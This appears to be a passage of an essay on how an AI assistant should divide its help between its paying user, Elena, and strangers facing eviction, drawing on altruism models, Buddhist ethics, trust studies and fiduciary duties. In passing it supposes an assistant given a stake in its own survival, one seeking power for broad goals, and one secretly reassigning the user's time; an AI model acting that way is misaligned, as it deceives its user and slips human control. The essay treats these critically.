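It is harder to say whether favouring people close to us is a limit of the same kind. In 1972, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we ought to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, distance alone can't excuse us from saving a child far away. The psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out only a few people, and recommends a more detached compassion. Lucius Caviola and colleagues have argued that preferences for nearby or familiar causes lead many donors to choose charities that do much less good than others. These objections are strongest when the recipients differ only in distance or familiarity. They don't rule out that a promise to Elena, or a fee she has paid, could be a reason to favour her.

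Losing human limits may also have drawbacks. Earp and colleagues suggest that care means less to people when attention isn't scarce, because giving it no longer shows much. They also worry that people who get used to a machine's endless patience will become less forgiving of their friends. These predictions are plausible, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test them.

Even someone who wants an artificial helper to copy human partiality has to decide whose partiality to copy. The two helpers used earlier to illustrate social discounting both give the hundredth-closest person a weight of 0.17, but the first gives the tenth-closest person a weight of 0.67 and the second gives that person 0.24. If Elena counts as the tenth-closest person and the people in the queue as the hundredth, copying the first helper gives her three hours and copying the second gives her one. Averaging the two would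 give her two hours, which neither helper would choose.

### What does helping cost a machine?

Every version of the helping rule compares *w* × *B* with *C*, the helper's loss. For a person who stays up all night helping with an eviction appeal, *C* includes lost sleep. Earp and colleagues assume that present AI systems aren't conscious and have no welfare to lose, so for these systems something else would have to replace *C*.

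Somebody else pays for the electricity and computing power that an artificial assistant uses. Suppose a job uses $3 of computing and is worth $10 to Elena. An assistant that gives her benefit a weight of *w* = 0.4 does the job, because 0.4 × $10 is $4, which is more than $3. If the company pays the $3, this weight describes how generous the company is with its money. If Elena pays, nobody is being altruistic, and she may reasonably want the assistant to do any job that is worth more to her than its price.

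Time is also limited, so an hour spent on the holiday can't be spent on an appeal. But the people in the queue bear that loss, and the calculation already includes them as recipients, so adding the lost hour to *C* would count it twice.

A system could also have needs of its own. Earp and colleagues point out that a machine with goals may need power or data to achieve them, even if it feels nothing. Such needs come closest to a real own cost, but they warn that these could conflict with people's needs. If an engineer gave an assistant a stake in its own survival so that it had something to sacrifice, its concern for people would then have to outweigh that stake. Language models' aversion to tedious work is another candidate for *C*, but if the aversion benefits nobody, it makes more sense to train it away than to weigh it against Elena's needs.

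The altruism weight loses much of its meaning when the helper gives up nothing by helping. A higher *w* then has the same effect as a higher β, as in the learning tasks, where helping a stranger required no sacrifice, so we can't tell a more caring machine from a more consistent one. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* shows something similar for agents with payoffs of their own. If an agent puts positive weights on its own payoff and another's, only the ratio of the weights affects which action it favours. The useful question for a machine with nothing of its own at stake is therefore how it divides its concern among other people, and the rows of the table differ in how they do this.

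Caring about their own losses protects people in one way, because it makes them reluctant to help someone who takes advantage of them. In the prisoner's dilemma used in that paper, two defectors get 1 each, while a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 and the defector gets 5. An agent that weights both payoffs equally will cooperate even with someone who is certain to defect, because it loses 1 and the other player gains 4. Accordingly, less empathic agents could systematically exploit strongly empathic ones in the simulations.

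Someone who invents an emergency every night could take up all ten hours of an assistant's time, leaving none for the other people in the queue. This would harm those people even if the assistant had no welfare of its own. An assistant with no self-interest to limit how much time it gives would need another safeguard, such as checking claims of need or capping each person's share.

### Care for everyone

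*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) proposes a much wider kind of care than most people manage. It defines stress as the gap between an agent's current state and its best state, and care as concern for relieving stress. It models this wider care on the bodhisattva, a figure in Mahayana Buddhism who takes responsibility for the flourishing of all sentient beings. A bodhisattva understands that there is no permanent self, and so stops giving itself special attention and finds everyone equally worthy of care.

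In the notation used here, every altruism weight becomes 1:

help if *B*₁ + *B*₂ + … + *B*ₙ > *C*

The helper's cost still counts, but only as one being's loss among many. In the social discounting formula, the weight at zero distance would be 1 and the steepness *k* would be 0, so concern wouldn't fall with distance. By contrast, an agent that ignored itself completely would accept a cost of 100 to give someone else a benefit of 1.

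On Elena's night, equal weights assign all ten hours to the queue. But "all sentient beings" also includes animals and people not yet born, so those hours may go to them instead. If an hour's work could improve the lives of 1,000 hens by 0.05 each, it would be worth 50, five times as much as an eviction appeal. The result then depends on how well anyone can compare a hen's welfare with a tenant's, and equal weights don't provide that comparison.

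Doctor and colleagues support their view with an example from biology. Cells joined by gap junctions share chemical signals so directly that a cell can't distinguish its neighbour's injury from its own. The cells cooperate because their shared self has grown, not because they have become less selfish. An assistant has no such connection with Elena or the tenants, and an eviction does it no harm. Sensors for other people's stress wouldn't be enough either, because somebody would still have to make the weights positive.

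The care also cannot be unlimited. Doctor and colleagues say that an agent's goals disappear if its care extends to every possible state. An assistant that cares about everyone but has only ten hours must still leave nearly all of them without help.

### Would people trust an impartial assistant?

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on this question. In one of its four studies, 1,030 people in the UK read about dilemmas in which a person could either do the most good or help someone closer to them. In one dilemma, an engineer had planned to spend a week building houses for a charity, but her mother was lonely and housebound after an operation. In another, a father could give his savings to a charity that fights malaria or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

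Participants favoured the person who was closer in about 67% of answers and the greater good in 22%, and were unsure in 11%. They then saw advice from either a human or an AI and rated how trustworthy the adviser was. They trusted an adviser less for recommending the greater good, and trusted the AI less than the human even when the advice was the same. The drop in trust for recommending the greater good didn't differ reliably between human and AI advisers.

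Much of that penalty may come from participants disagreeing with the advice. When Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, they found no remaining difference in trust between partial and impartial advisers. That result needs rechecking because the published table pairs a large test statistic (74.49) with a *p*-value of 0.861, which is inconsistent. If the result holds, people who agree with impartial advice don't trust the adviser less for giving it.

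Participants were also more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. This weakens the argument that copying human care would make machines predictable, since people seem to expect machines to be less partial than humans. They don't necessarily prefer machines that way, though.

What people want also depends on the adviser's role. Myers and Everett describe earlier research in which people thought someone who put the greater good before special obligations would make a worse friend but a better political leader. An experiment with 23,000 people in 22 countries similarly found that leaders gained trust when they supported sending medicine wherever it would do the most good. An adviser's manner may also matter. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* reports that people trusted a warm chatbot more when the stakes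 were low, but attributed more moral agency to a competent one when the stakes were high.

None of these participants was in Elena's position, because they judged advice to somebody else and the adviser wasn't using up time they had paid for. People may well want other people's assistants to be impartial and their own to be loyal. In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found this pattern with self-driving cars. People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect the people inside.

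### Choosing the weights another way

One alternative is to keep the structure of the models and choose the weights by argument. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses the best-known argument of this kind, from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that the AI's do too, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever every person does. Given shared beliefs about the facts, its utility must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

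*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone equally likely to be any of the people affected would choose equal weights. If you were equally likely to be Elena or any one of ten strangers in the queue, your expected benefit would be 100/11, or about 9.1, if the queue got every hour, and 2.1 if Elena did.

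*Beyond Preferences* objects that people's utilities may not be comparable in this way, and that impartial AI is politically infeasible because it conflicts with the incentives of every developer able to build it. Elena's case illustrates the second problem. She knows she isn't in the queue, and she may cancel her subscription if her holiday never gets planned. A possible compromise is to give her the first hour, which reduces the total benefit by only 2 (the 98 in the table).

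Designers could also aim for the judgments people would endorse after reflection. Elena might decide on reflection that a better hotel matters less than somebody's home. But reflection doesn't always make people more generous, as Small and colleagues found when they taught people about the identifiable victim effect. *Beyond Preferences* also notes that it is far from clear how to turn ideal reflection into something a machine can follow.

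*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) tries to make this more practical. It proposes that a machine follow principles that people with different values would accept through a fair process, using simpler approximations when time or information is short. An assistant can't negotiate between Elena and the queue every night, but it could follow a general rule that both sides would probably have accepted, such as finishing a user's basic request before helping anyone else.

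*Beyond Preferences* recommends norms suited to an assistant's role. Under these norms, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what its user wants, respects her values and leaves hard choices to her. It promotes her interests without harming or endangering others. On Elena's night, it would plan the holiday. If the charity used the same software to manage its queue, the role would require it to treat tenants impartially. This approach fits the evidence that people want different things from friends and leaders, and it doesn't require a single weight for every situation.

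Lawyers and financial advisers already have roles like this, with duties of loyalty to their clients. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that AI developers owe users similar duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. In that account, the main threat to Elena comes from the company rather than the strangers in the queue, because the company may profit from keeping her talking. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) adds that a loyal adviser should still respect her freedom to make choices it considers unwise.

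Role norms give the least guidance about help that nobody has asked for. A rule against harming strangers doesn't require an assistant to help them. Askell and colleagues distinguish the people Claude acts on behalf of from third parties, whose interests should still count, but this distinction doesn't determine how much. *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, from the research group Forethought, argues that assistants should sometimes benefit other people even when doing so is slightly worse for the user. One of its examples is a financial adviser who mentions the option of leaving money to charity. According to Forethought, OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid them from pursuing benefits to society as a separate goal.

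Forethought acknowledges that companies could use such behaviour to spread their own values, and that a machine with broad goals for society might seek power to achieve them. Forethought therefore recommends uncontroversial, openly published habits that give way to human control and to rules against deception. This would exclude the assistant that counts everyone equally and reassigns Elena's whole night, but it would allow smaller acts.

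Elena's tenth hour is worth 0.8 to her and 10 to a tenant facing eviction. Giving that hour away is worthwhile for anyone who weights a stranger's benefit at more than 0.08 of Elena's, and even the low human weight of one ninth is above that. The assistant could tell her that the plan is nearly finished and ask whether it may spend the last hour on the tenant's appeal, and she might well agree. If it took the hour without telling her, the tenant would benefit just as much, but the company would have failed in its duty of candour.
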